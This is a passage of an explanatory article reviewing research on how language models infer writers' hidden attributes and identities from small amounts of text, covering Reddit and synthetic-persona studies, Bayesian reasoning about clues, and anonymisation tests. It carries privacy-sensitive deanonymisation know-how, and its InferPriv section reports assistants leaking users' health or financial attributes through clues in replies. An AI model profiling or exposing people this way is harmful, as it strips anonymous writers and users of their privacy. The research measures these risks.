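# How well language models infer hidden attributes from small amounts of text, and how that changes from one model generation to the next

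## What it means to infer a hidden attribute from little text

A large language model is a program trained on very large collections of human writing to produce text by predicting what comes next. These models can often work out facts about a writer that the text does not mention, such as the country they live in, their approximate age or their occupation. Sometimes they can also name the writer. These inferences may require only a paragraph of text.

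Sparse-evidence inference means working out a hidden attribute, a fact about the writer that the text does not state, from a small amount of text. Attribute inference predicts a property that many people share, such as an age group or occupation, while author identification names the person who wrote the text. Both matter for privacy because someone who writes an anonymous peer review or forum post is relying on the text not to reveal who they are.

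### What counts as inference

A correct answer about a writer does not by itself show inference. The model might have got there by another route:

- Reading a stated fact. If a post begins "As a nurse in Leeds", a model that answers "nurse" has only read the post.
- Recalling a memorized text. If the same passage appeared in the training data with its author's name attached, the model may reproduce the name without using any clue in the writing.
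- Searching the web. A model with a search tool can look for matching sentences, or for other accounts that mention the same events.

Researchers can design a test so that a model can neither look up who wrote a text nor recall it from training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text with no tools or web access. They used peer reviews whose authorship had never been public, and other writing that appeared after the models' training data ended.

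The line between stating an attribute and implying it is hard to draw. A writer who complains about the queue at a particular tram stop has nearly said where they live. For this reason, *Truesight*, a LessWrong post that proposes a benchmark for inferring hidden attributes, suggests masking the names of places and organisations. It focuses mainly on what a model can infer from style alone: word choice, syntax, typical errors and the rhythm of sentences. Sparse-evidence inference also covers clues from content, so a high score on unmasked text doesn't show which kind of clue the model used.

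This ability is informally called "truesight". Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, uses the word in *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* (2025) for a model's capacity to infer facts about the process that produced a text, particularly its author. Gwern also keeps a bibliography on the subject, the *'truesight (stylometry)' directory* (2023), though the page may have started under a different name. By early 2024, the word was in use among people who experimented with base models, which have been pretrained but haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants. It probably comes from the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, in which the spell *True Seeing* grants truesight, "the ability to see things as they actually are" (D&D SRD). Creatures with this sense can see through a shapeshifter's disguise (Forgotten Realms Wiki).

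### Why predicting text rewards estimating the writer

A language model doesn't need to be trained specifically to infer hidden attributes. During pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The documents usually aren't labeled with the writer's age, job or home town.

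The argument that such training nevertheless favours inference about writers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to the actual next token, and for nothing else.
2. Different people continue the same words in different ways.
3. The words so far contain evidence about who is writing.
4. So a model that uses this evidence will predict better than an otherwise equal model that ignores it, and training will favour it.

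In symbols, the best possible prediction is an average over the people who might be writing:

p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(writer | text so far) × p(next token | text so far, writer)

The probability of the next word is a sum over all possible writers, weighted by how likely each one is given the text so far. Suppose a text reads "The building has four floors and no", and a British writer would continue with "lift" 90% of the time and an American writer 2% of the time. If the two are equally likely, the model should give "lift" a probability of 46%. If earlier spellings make a British writer 95% likely, the figure rises to about 86%. Inferring the writer's nationality therefore improves the model's predictions of such words, even if the model never states the nationality.

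There is good evidence for the second premise. Researchers usually measure prediction by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is still choosing between, so lower is better. In *Human Language Modeling*, Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022) trained a model on social media posts to draw on each person's earlier messages. Its perplexity on new people was 26.1, against 48.5 for a similar model trained on the same collection one message at a time. Part of that gain must come from having more text, whoever wrote it. Other studies report smaller effects. In *Exploring the Value of Personalized Word Embeddings*, Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2020) gave each user their own numerical representations of words, combined these with generic ones, and cut perplexity by 4.7%. Knowing the author seems to help most at the start of a document. *The Author-Topic Model for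 Authors and Documents* (2012) describes a statistical model of research papers that benefited from knowing the author when it had seen only a few words of a new paper, since the author's name already suggested the topic.

A model could get these gains by estimating something about the writer, or just by learning that "lift" tends to follow "flat" and "colour". Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, found that a small neural network formed something that worked as an estimate of the author, and that this estimate steered its output. The experiment used an artificial world with three types of author. One type believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and the last believed everything in both. Andreas generated 10,000 documents of ten statements each and trained the network to predict them without author labels. A simple classifier using only the network's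 internal state after the fifth token identified the author type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the internal state to its average for A-type documents, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time.

Real text is much messier than this, and Andreas says real models infer a writer's state less cleanly. The closest real example in the same paper is an earlier experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted whether a rating was positive or negative with 92% accuracy.

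The argument establishes an incentive. It does not say how much a model will learn, and there are several reasons to expect the amount to vary:

- Some attributes barely affect wording. A model gains little by estimating them, however much a reader might want to know them.
- Ordinary training shuffles documents and treats two texts by the same person as unrelated, as Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, point out. They put authors' earlier texts in front of an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters and trained simple classifiers on its internal representations. Scores fell on all six tasks that concerned a single document, such as predicting the rating that goes with a review. After further training on documents grouped by author, the scores rose above where they had started. Ordinary training had apparently left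 some of the available skill unlearned.
- Chat assistants go through more training after pretraining, often with rewards for answers that people prefer. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that such models are no longer good next-token predictors. They may keep what they learned about writers, but the argument no longer applies to them directly.

How well a model infers the author of a text has to be measured by testing. Gwern suggests forcing the model to treat one person's text as another's and seeing how much worse its predictions become.

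### Odds and bits

Bayes' rule describes how far a clue should move a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the clue appears when the belief is true, divided by how often it appears when the belief is false.

Example – Is the writer a nurse?

If one in ten people who post on a health forum is a nurse, the odds that a given poster is a nurse start at 1 to 9. If the post uses ward slang that appears in 6% of posts by nurses and 1% of posts by everyone else, the likelihood ratio is 6, and the odds become 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. If it also contains a phrase that is three times as common among nurses, the odds become 18 to 9, a probability of 67%. Either clue alone would have left the probability at 40% or less.

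The second multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent, meaning that among nurses, and among everyone else, people who use the slang are no more likely than others to use the phrase. Clues in real writing often overlap, and a model that counts the same evidence twice will produce overconfident estimates.

Bits measure both how much evidence a clue provides and how much a task requires. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so a likelihood ratio of 6 is about 2.6 bits. Identifying one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits.

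| What the model has to settle | Equally likely options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no attribute with even odds | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight age groups | 8 | 3 |
| One of the 3,342 reviewers in a test by Desai and colleagues | 3,342 | 11.7 |
| One person alive | about 8 billion | about 33 |

Inferring an attribute takes fewer bits than the number in its row if some values are more common than others. If 90% of a group share the same answer, learning a member's answer supplies about half a bit on average. The 33 bits for identifying a person are also an upper limit, since an English-language review of a machine-learning paper rules out nearly everyone alive even before considering style.

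Attribute inference and author identification should be treated as different tasks mainly because a yes-or-no attribute carries 1 bit of information at most, while singling out an author can take 33. In early 2024 janus, a pseudonymous writer who experiments with base models, gave the base version of GPT-4 a forum comment and looked at the probability it assigned to the commenter's name. The probability was about 0.005% when the model saw a comment by somebody else from the same discussion, and about 1,098 times higher, or 6%, when it saw the person's own comment. That increase is roughly 10 bits of evidence, enough to turn even odds on a yes-or-no attribute into a thousand to one. It wasn't enough to identify the commenter, since the model still ranked three other names higher.

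A model could in principle combine inferred attributes to identify a writer by name. Twelve independent yes-or-no attributes with even odds would distinguish 4,096 people, more than the total number of reviewers in the table. In practice errors accumulate, so a model that is right 90% of the time on each attribute gets all twelve right only 28% of the time. Attributes also overlap, as occupation and income do, so the second adds less information once the model has inferred the first.

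Identification also depends on exposure, meaning how much of a writer's text, or text about them, was probably in the training data. A model can estimate a stranger's age from patterns common to many people, but it can only name someone whose name it has seen. Exposure can also inflate scores on tests of attribute inference, because a model that recognises a well-known writer can recall their age and home town instead of inferring them from the text.

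### Tasks and scores

In a closed-set task, the model chooses the author from a given list, while in an open-world task it must name the author without one. A closed-set score means little unless the reader knows the length of the list, because guessing is right half the time with two candidates but only 1% of the time with a hundred. Guessing is almost never right in an open-world task, so even a low score can be informative.

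The most common score is top-1 accuracy, the share of texts for which the model's first answer is correct. Some studies also report top-k accuracy, the share for which the correct answer is among the model's first k guesses.

Top-1 accuracy on an attribute should be compared with the base rate, which is how common the attribute is in the tested group. If 70% of the writers in a test are men, a program that always answers "man" scores 70% without reading the text, so a model that scores 75% is only slightly better.

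Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are correct. Recall is the share of actual cases that the model finds. When an attribute is rare, precision can be very low even if the model looks accurate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 writers have some attribute, and a model detects it in 90% of them but also wrongly reports it in 10% of the others. The model will identify 9 writers correctly and 99 incorrectly, so its recall is 90% and its precision is about 8%.

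In author identification, a model can raise its precision by answering only when it is confident, though this lowers recall. On the recent public texts that Desai and colleagues collected, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author 27% of the time. It reported a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Someone who kept only those answers would have the right author for about 22% of all the texts, close to the 27% from keeping every answer, with far fewer wrong names.

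A model's stated confidence is useful only if it tracks how often the model is right. A model is well calibrated if, of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. Fable 5.2 was too cautious, with an average stated confidence of 17% and an accuracy of 27%. Its confidence still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so a person could use it to choose among them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the weakest model at naming authors in the same study, reported the highest average confidence.

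### Before language models

People were inferring authorship from style long before language models existed. The best-known statistical case is *The Federalist*, 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pseudonym in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the United States Constitution. Historians disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison had written twelve of them. In the early 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted small words such as "upon", which writers use at fairly steady rates whatever the subject. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison hardly ever used it. Mosteller and Wallace combined the evidence from many such words using Bayes' rule and concluded that Madison had very probably written all twelve. This was a closed-set task with two candidates, so attributing each essay took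 only one bit of information, and both men had left plenty of undisputed writing for comparison.

Later methods came closer to language modelling. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey of the field, describes one in which a researcher builds a separate predictive model from each candidate's known writing and attributes a disputed text to the candidate whose model predicts it best. The survey also shows that results could be fragile. A neural network by Bagnall won the English and Greek parts of a 2015 authorship verification competition but did badly on the Dutch part, where the known and disputed texts came from very different genres.

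In 2012, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues tested the closed-set task at a much larger scale in *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification*. They used 100,000 blog authors as candidates, so identifying one required nearly 17 bits of information. Their system ranked the right author first in over 20% of cases and in the top 20 in about 35%. When they let the system decline to answer, precision rose to over 80% and recall fell by half.

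In a landmark 2013 study of attribute inference, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel predicted personal traits of some 58,000 volunteers from their Facebook likes rather than their writing. Given one person from each group, their model could tell a Democrat from a Republican 85% of the time and a gay man from a heterosexual man 88% of the time. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked anything explicitly connected with being gay, so the model relied mostly on many likes that each revealed little.

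Each of these systems had to be prepared for its particular task. Mosteller and Wallace needed essays of known authorship by both candidates, Narayanan and colleagues needed other posts by every blogger on the list, and Kosinski and colleagues needed thousands of people who had already disclosed the trait. A current language model needs one text and a question in plain English.

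## Inferring location, age, sex, occupation and income

Most research on attribute inference with language models builds on *Beyond Memorization*, an October 2023 study of Reddit users. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 users and asked them to infer eight attributes of each user: age, sex, location, place of birth, occupation, income, education and relationship status. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, matched the researchers' labels 85.5% of the time without any training for the task. How well this figure measures inference depends on how the researchers chose and labelled the users.

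### The Reddit study

The researchers drew the users at random from people who had commented in any of 381 Reddit forums between 2012 and early 2016. They chose these forums, which include ones for particular cities, professions and age groups, because comments there often touch on personal attributes. The average user had written 11 comments. Most users' comments totaled less than 4,000 characters, a page or two of a book, and the longest set totaled about 12,000.

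Two of the researchers read every user's comments and wrote down what they could work out, which took about 112 hours. They rated each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were, and again for how hard the attribute had been to infer:

1. The user states the fact outright.
2. The fact follows in one easy step, as when someone mentions "my wife".
3. The fact takes some reasoning, such as working out an age from the year a user finished school.
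4. The fact takes a web search, for example for the name of a local business.
5. The fact takes a web search and considerable further effort.

The labelers could see which forum each comment came from, while the models saw only the comments and their dates. For the test, the researchers kept the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of.

Each model read all of a user's comments together, reasoned step by step and gave three guesses for each attribute, best guess first. An age counted as correct if it was within five years of the label. An answer vaguer than the label, such as "Ohio" for someone in Cleveland, did not count.

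| Attribute | Users with a label (of 520) | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

Across all attributes, the correct answer was among GPT-4's three guesses 95.2% of the time. Smaller models did much worse, with Meta's Llama 2 scoring 51% in its 7-billion-parameter version and 66% in its 70-billion-parameter version. The income figure rests on only 40 labels, so its margin of error is about 15 points either way. It rose to 87% when GPT-4 had a second guess, partly because the model tended to answer "low income" for people the labelers had marked as having no income.

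People have no separate score on this test because they wrote the answers, so the closest comparison is how often the two labelers agreed. About a quarter of the data was labeled by both, and where both were at least quite certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels, or 90%. GPT-4 therefore agreed with a labeler almost as often as another labeler did, without the forum names and search engine the labelers had. It scored 92.7% on the 222 labels they agreed on. GPT-4 processed all the users in 27.5 minutes for about $20, compared with roughly $2,250 for the labelers' time at $20 an hour.

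The comments were old enough to have been in the models' training data. To check for memorization, the researchers gave models the beginning of each of the 720 longest comments and compared what the models wrote next with the real ending. The only close matches were text that is common online, such as links to well-known websites and two famous jokes. The models were therefore unlikely to be reciting the comments, though a model can learn something from a text it can't repeat. The researchers couldn't run the check on Anthropic's Claude models.

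Example – The hook turn

In one example, which the researchers wrote to resemble a real comment, a user complains about a nasty intersection on the way to work: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the user lives in Melbourne. A hook turn is a right turn made from the left-hand lane, and Melbourne is known for using it so that cars waiting to turn don't block trams.

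Suppose that one in 200 people who comment on such a forum lives in Melbourne, and that people there mention hook turns 2,000 times as often as everyone else. The odds that a commenter lives in Melbourne are then 1 to 199, and a mention of hook turns raises them to 2,000 to 199, a probability of 91%. The rest of the sentence alone would leave the probability close to one in 200, since people in every large city have a commute and an intersection they dislike.

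### Labels that people could guess

The labelers produced a usable label for 1,066 of the 4,160 possible facts (eight attributes for each of 520 users), or 26%. They could label income for only 40 users. GPT-4's score of 85.5% therefore covers only facts that a careful reader had already worked out, which are easier to infer than average.

Nobody knows how GPT-4 would have done on the other 74% of the facts. If it had got them all wrong, its accuracy over all 4,160 would have been 22%. The real figure must be higher, because even a blind guess at someone's sex is right about half the time. But the study is not evidence that GPT-4 could work out the income of even one in ten Reddit users.

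The selection can also hide a model's skill. A model would get no credit for picking up a clue that both labelers missed, and it would lose a point for being right where a labeler was wrong. Such a test can show that a model matches people, but it is badly suited to showing that a model has surpassed them.

Many of the labels also required no inference. Before the researchers dropped the uncertain ones, 311 of 1,184 labels had a hardness of 1, meaning the user had stated the fact. These included 45 of the 79 occupation labels. Another 561 labels took one easy step, and only 89 were hard enough to need a web search.

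Staab and colleagues report GPT-4's accuracy at each hardness level for five of the attributes: location, age, occupation, place of birth and income. Accuracy was 85.0% for stated facts, about 78% at levels 2 and 3, 84.2% at level 4 and 69.2% at level 5. So the high overall score does not come only from reading stated facts. The level 5 figure is based on 13 labels, so it's hard to say how well GPT-4 does on the most difficult cases.

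### Invented people with known attributes

Staab and colleagues did not release the Reddit comments, because they contained personal data. To give other researchers something to test on, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, built a collection of invented Reddit threads called SynthPAI. They made it in four steps:

1. GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles of imaginary people, with a value for each of the same eight attributes and a description of how the person writes.
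2. Language models played these people and replied to one another in 103 threads. Their instructions were to write comments that strongly reflected the profile without stating any attribute.
3. GPT-4 marked which attributes it could infer from each comment, and a person checked and corrected the marks.
4. The researchers combined the marks for each imaginary person and dropped any label that did not match the profile.

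The resulting dataset, SynthPAI, contains 7,823 comments, about 26 per person, with an average length of 106 characters, and 1,110 labels. When 40 volunteers tried to tell the comments from real Reddit comments, they were right 51.9% of the time, hardly better than chance. However, *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that SynthPAI's users have written less than real Reddit users and that their posts are much shorter.

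When GPT-4 read everything a person had written, it scored 76%, about ten points lower than on the real comments. Yukhymenko and colleagues think the main reason is the ban on stating attributes, since real users sometimes give their age, income and home town in a single post. Accuracy fell most for relationship status, from 91.5% to 79.2%.

SynthPAI solves one problem with the Reddit labels, because the researchers know the true answer for every imaginary person. The problem of guessable texts remains, because step 2 plants clues in the comments and step 4 keeps only the labels where the clues worked. Before step 4, the labels matched the profiles 83% of the time. In the other 17%, the text had pointed a careful reader to the wrong answer, and it would mislead a model too.

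*Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (Kim, Jeon and Shin, 2025) measures how much planted clues matter. The researchers were developing software that rewrites text to hide personal attributes, and they first tested how much GPT-4 could infer from the unedited text. It scored 62.5% on single comments by 25 of SynthPAI's imaginary people. The researchers then generated 500 new texts for the same 25 people, with personal information included in the context. GPT-4's score rose to 84.6%, and its accuracy on age rose from 41% to 92%. The people and the guessing model were the same, so the difference comes from how the texts were written. Scores on synthetic text therefore depend heavily on how much personal information the writing model is told to include.

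### One decisive clue or many weak ones

The mention of a hook turn is almost enough to identify the location. Location often takes little reasoning to infer, because places have their own slang, shops, transport fares and events, which a model may have read about. In the Reddit study, 38 labels on the five attributes above took a web search but little further effort, and 31 of them were locations. GPT-4 did better on labels of this kind than on those that took reasoning but no search, perhaps because it already knew what the labelers had to look up.

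Inferring age or income usually calls for reasoning rather than a search. In SynthPAI, whose labels carry the same hardness ratings, about 77% of the age labels and 71% of the income labels were at level 3, which calls for reasoning. By contrast, 57% of the location labels were at level 4 or 5, which call for a search.

Sometimes a reader can calculate a user's approximate age from a dated memory. In one of the Reddit study's examples, a user remembers watching the 1969 moon landing while in first grade. First graders are about six, so the user was born around 1963 and would have been about 60 in 2023. But few comments contain a dated memory, so a reader more often has to rely on clues such as a mention of teenage children, a slightly old-fashioned phrase or a complaint about sore knees.

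Suppose each such clue doubles the odds that the writer is over 50. If one writer in four is over 50, the odds start at 1 to 3. Five independent clues bring them to 32 to 3, a probability of 91%. It would take 11 such clues to match the evidence from the words "hook turn" in the earlier example. The clues also overlap, since people with teenage children are more likely to have bad knees, so the number needed would be higher in practice.

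To use weak clues well, a model must have learned how attributes correlate in the population. Staab and colleagues tested this with census records instead of text. They gave GPT-4 a few facts about each of 1,000 people in New York who were born outside the United States. To predict income, for example, it received the person's area, marital status, occupation, citizenship and sex. GPT-4 did noticeably better than a program that always gives the most common answer, and on income, sex and place of birth it almost matched a statistical model trained on around 100,000 similar records. It had evidently learned these patterns during its ordinary training.

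If location rests on a few decisive clues, then removing those clues should hurt it most. Two tests bear this out:

- Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial tool that replaces names, places, organisations, dates and numbers with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%. Across the five attributes that the tool could mask, it fell by 32 points on labels that took a search but no great further effort, and by 14 points on labels that took reasoning. On the 13 hardest labels it fell by only 8 points, which amounts to a single label.
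- Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, rewrite SynthPAI comments until they gave away less. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 46% to 7%, and on occupation from 65% to 31%. On income it only fell from 61% to 51%, and on age it rose slightly, from 41% to 47%.

The base rate accounts for a good part of the second result, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that weak clues survive rewriting. Half of SynthPAI's 300 people have a medium income. A program that always answers "medium" would score about 50% if the people with income labels resemble the rest, so GPT-4's 51% after rewriting may involve no inference. A fixed guess at age is also right fairly often, because any answer within five years counts. For location, always naming the same city would rarely be right, because the 300 people live in 163 different places.

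The base rate also affects how the attributes compare before any text is rewritten. With everything a person had written, GPT-4 scored 80.0% on location and 66.7% on income. This gap understates the difference in how much GPT-4 inferred from the text, because nearly all of the location score reflects evidence in the text, while always guessing the most common income category would achieve most of the income score.

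### Tests in which nobody guessed the label

Staab and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a dataset whose labels do not depend on a reader's guess. It came from PAN, a yearly competition in text forensics, which in 2018 asked entrants to predict the sex of Twitter users from 100 tweets each. Half the users were women, so the base rate was 50%. GPT-4 was right for 1,715 of 1,900 English-language users, or 90%. The best entry in the competition had scored 82% after training on 3,000 labeled users. The comparison is not exact, because the competition's test set was unavailable and Staab and colleagues used part of its training data instead. Even so, the 90% is better evidence of skill than the 97.8% for sex in the Reddit study, because it includes users whose sex was hard to tell.

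*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used labels from Reddit users themselves. Some forums let users attach a short tag to their name, and many put their age and sex in it. The researchers collected 208 such users with a total of 93,591 comments and removed comments that directly disclosed age or sex. They then gave GPT-4o each user's history with a prompt like the one in the original Reddit study. It scored 92.1% on age and sex together and 93.8% on sex alone. The scoring was lenient, since an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age.

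The study used about 450 comments per user, which is far more than a small amount of text. GraphProfiler, the system the study is named after, builds a network of facts from a user's posts, records which post each fact came from, and cites the posts behind each answer. Its accuracy was a little lower, at 80.8% for age and 88.5% for sex. For a typical user it cited around 3% of the posts, or about a dozen out of 450, which offers some evidence about how much of the text mattered.

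When the researchers then gave GPT-4o only the cited posts, it got 51.9% of the answers right, compared with 7.5% when it was given the same number of posts chosen at random. Guessing would score far higher than 7.5% for sex, so the model must often have declined to answer. A dozen well-chosen posts seem to hold much of the relevant evidence, but someone has to find them first, and here the system did so by reading all the posts.

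How much difference does the amount of text make? SynthPAI allows a rough comparison, because GPT-4 has been through it both ways:

| Attribute | Everything the person wrote | A single comment |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 80.0% | 46.3% |
| Age | 69.4% | 40.6% |
| Sex | 92.8% | 86.9% |
| Occupation | 73.9% | 65.2% |
| Income | 66.7% | 61.2% |

The left column comes from Yukhymenko and colleagues and the right from Kim and colleagues, who used only 25 of the 300 people and gave half marks for near misses on location and occupation. Without the half marks, the single-comment scores for those two would be lower. Scores for location and age fall the most when the model sees only one comment. A longer history probably helps with location because the writer has more chances to mention something local, and with age because more weak clues add up. Scores for sex and income fall little, but the income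 score was not far above its base rate even with the full history.

### Scores of successive models

Researchers have run some of these tests on newer models, but the conditions changed from one study to the next, so the scores alone don't establish a trend. The table lists those conditions alongside the overall score on all eight attributes.

| Texts | Guessing model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
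| Real Reddit comments | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 51% | Staab and colleagues; everything the person wrote |
| Real Reddit comments | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 66% | Same test |
| Real Reddit comments | GPT-4 | 85.5% | Same test |
| SynthPAI | GPT-4 | 76% | Yukhymenko and colleagues; same prompt and scoring as the Reddit study |
| SynthPAI | GPT-4 | 62.5% | Kim and colleagues; single comments, 25 people, half marks for some near misses |
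| SynthPAI | GPT-4o | 88.7% | Khan and colleagues; 269 people, 700 labels, vaguer answers accepted |
| SynthPAI | Probably DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.7% | Shen and colleagues; different subset, apparently single comments |

The last row comes from *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), another study of software that hides personal attributes. Its main experiments used DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from late 2025, so that model probably guessed the attributes.

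These scores don't reliably measure progress between models, because the models did not all take the same test under the same conditions. GPT-4's two scores on SynthPAI are 13.5 points apart, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Khan and colleagues accepted the right country or region where the label named a city, but Yukhymenko and colleagues did not, so it's impossible to tell how much of GPT-4o's higher score reflects a better model. The 60.7% in the last row also doesn't mean that models got worse between 2023 and 2026. That model scored above GPT-4's single-comment results for income (75% against 61%) and below them for location (33% against 46%), as one would expect if the two studies had used different comments and marked them differently.

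Dataset names can also mislead. Shen and colleagues report 65.0% on a dataset they call PersonalReddit, but that name belongs to the unpublished collection of real comments. Their dataset contains questions and answers, and appears to be a set of 525 synthetic examples that Staab and colleagues released in place of the real comments. GPT-4 scored 73.7% on those examples in 2023.

Comparisons within a single study are safer. In the Reddit study, the larger Llama 2 beat the smaller one by 15 points on the same texts. Yukhymenko and colleagues gave 18 models the same SynthPAI test in 2024 and found that larger models did better within every family and that newer releases such as Llama 3 improved on older ones. GPT-4 came first, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus close behind. Models tested in both studies ranked in the same order. Weaker models may remain well behind. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive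 Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy of around 50% for openly available models on unaltered text. Refusals can also affect these comparisons, since Google's models declined about 11% of requests in the Reddit study and Llama 2 declined none.

This evidence supports the view that attribute inference improves as models become more capable in general, but it does not show how fast, or whether progress has continued since 2024. Testing current models on the original Reddit labels would help only a little. Two careful people agreed on 90% of those labels and GPT-4 already scored 85.5%, so even a much better model could score only slightly higher.

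### What an assistant's own messages give away

In all of these tests, the model guesses attributes from text somebody else wrote. Messages that an assistant writes on a person's behalf can also let readers infer that person's attributes. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with five recent models.

In one test, an assistant had a memory for each of 10 invented people. Each memory held 27 ordinary statements about the person's background and daily life, plus three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, a religion or financial distress. The assistant replied to a routine message, for example from somebody booking a hotel for a conference. A separate model read only the message and the reply, and guessed what sensitive attribute the person might have. The test had 950 cases and excluded tasks that the assistant could not complete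 properly without using the sensitive information.

Huang and colleagues also corrected for the base rate. They ran the same tasks without the three sensitive records, counted how often the guessing model still named the attribute, and subtracted that from the result. The remainder is the share of cases in which the model named the attribute because of the sensitive records.

With an ordinary prompt, the guessing model's first guess was right in 17% of cases for Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash and 60% for Muse-Spark-1.3, with the other three models in between. Some of these replies named the attribute directly. When the researchers told the assistants to protect the user's privacy, Gemini-3.8-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol stopped naming it, but the guess was still right in 13% and 21% of cases, respectively. The replies contained clues such as a request for a small fridge to keep medication cool,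 which suggests diabetes, or for food without added salt, which suggests high blood pressure. A case counted if any of five replies revealed the attribute, so the risk from a single message is lower.

One practical request can be enough for an inference, so these clues are more like the hook turn than the weak signs of age or income. A separate model did the guessing, and the percentages depend on what each assistant included in its replies, so they do not rank the five models by their ability to infer attributes.

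## Inferring beliefs, political leaning and personality

Someone's age and home town are matters of fact, but it is less clear what counts as a right answer about their beliefs or personality. Researchers have tested models against four targets, and the table applies each one to a person who has posted about their garden.

| Target | Question about the gardener | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
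| An opinion implied by the text | Do they prefer wildflowers to lawns? | A careful reading of the post |
| An opinion on an unrelated question | Do they want more public spending on mass transit? | Their answer to a survey |
| A political label | Are they a Republican or a Democrat? | The party they say they support |
| A personality score | How conscientious are they? | Their answers to a questionnaire |

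Models are very good at recognizing opinions that a text implies. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.3 70B distinguished left-leaning from right-leaning political statements with 98% accuracy on one dataset and 84.5% on another, which came from a survey of Harris and Trump supporters. These statements were openly political, so the scores don't measure what a model can infer about someone who is writing about another subject.

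Example – The gardening post

Someone posts on a forum, "Finally dug up the last of the front lawn and planted milkweed. The bees found it within a day." The writer clearly prefers wildflowers to grass. If the forum has equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and Democrats write posts like this 1.5 times as often as Republicans do, the odds that the writer is a Democrat rise from 1:1 to 1.5:1, a probability of 60%.

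Suppose a model guesses a writer's party correctly 60% of the time and uses only that guess to predict whether the writer wants more spending on mass transit. If 70% of Democrats want more spending and 70% of Republicans don't, the model will be right about transit 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). A weak clue to someone's party therefore helps very little in predicting their opinion on a particular question.

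### Party from non-political text

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested how well models can guess an American's party from text about other subjects. They used two groups of people:

- 3,511 members of a debating website, Debate.org, who had given their party as Republican or Democratic.
- 1,992 Reddit users whose comments had gone down well in a forum for conservatives or a forum for Democrats. The researchers took the forum as the person's party, removed the comments from those two forums, and kept up to 100 recent comments from elsewhere.

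OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B guessed a person's party from one text at a time and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A text was everything the person had written in one debate or one Reddit forum. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over the two parties. With two groups of equal size, an F1 score is usually close to the share of correct answers.

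| Method | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best conventional classifier trained for the task, one text | 0.612 | 0.579 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one text | 0.619 | 0.534 |
| GPT-4o, one text | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4o, one non-political text | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| GPT-4o, a person's non-political texts combined | 0.685 | 0.799 |

For the last row, the researchers took a majority vote among the texts GPT-4o was most confident about. Combining texts helped more on Reddit, probably because the Reddit users had about 23 texts each, while the debaters had only six.

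Non-political text can still be close to politics. On Debate.org, GPT-4o's score for a person's combined texts was 0.742 for debates about religion and 0.687 for health, which included arguments about abortion. Scores were lower for sports, music, fashion and films. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) notes that researchers who predict political leaning don't usually filter out non-political texts, which makes it hard to separate the evidence in political texts from the evidence in non-political ones. In a stricter version, Lee and colleagues also removed texts that a classifier had flagged as political, and they report that accuracy remained strong.

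GPT-4o tended to be more confident about texts that contained words such as "Tesla" or "Taylor Swift" than about texts with words such as "car" or "foods". It did no better than chance when its confidence rating was lowest, and scored above 0.8 when the rating was highest. A guess based on a single post about milkweed would probably be little better than chance, but a hundred posts by the same gardener on various subjects might be enough for a fairly good one.

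These scores probably overstate how well GPT-4o would do with the general public. People who comment in partisan forums are likely to leave more political clues elsewhere, and the test left out everyone who supports neither party.

### Survey answers from a person's own words

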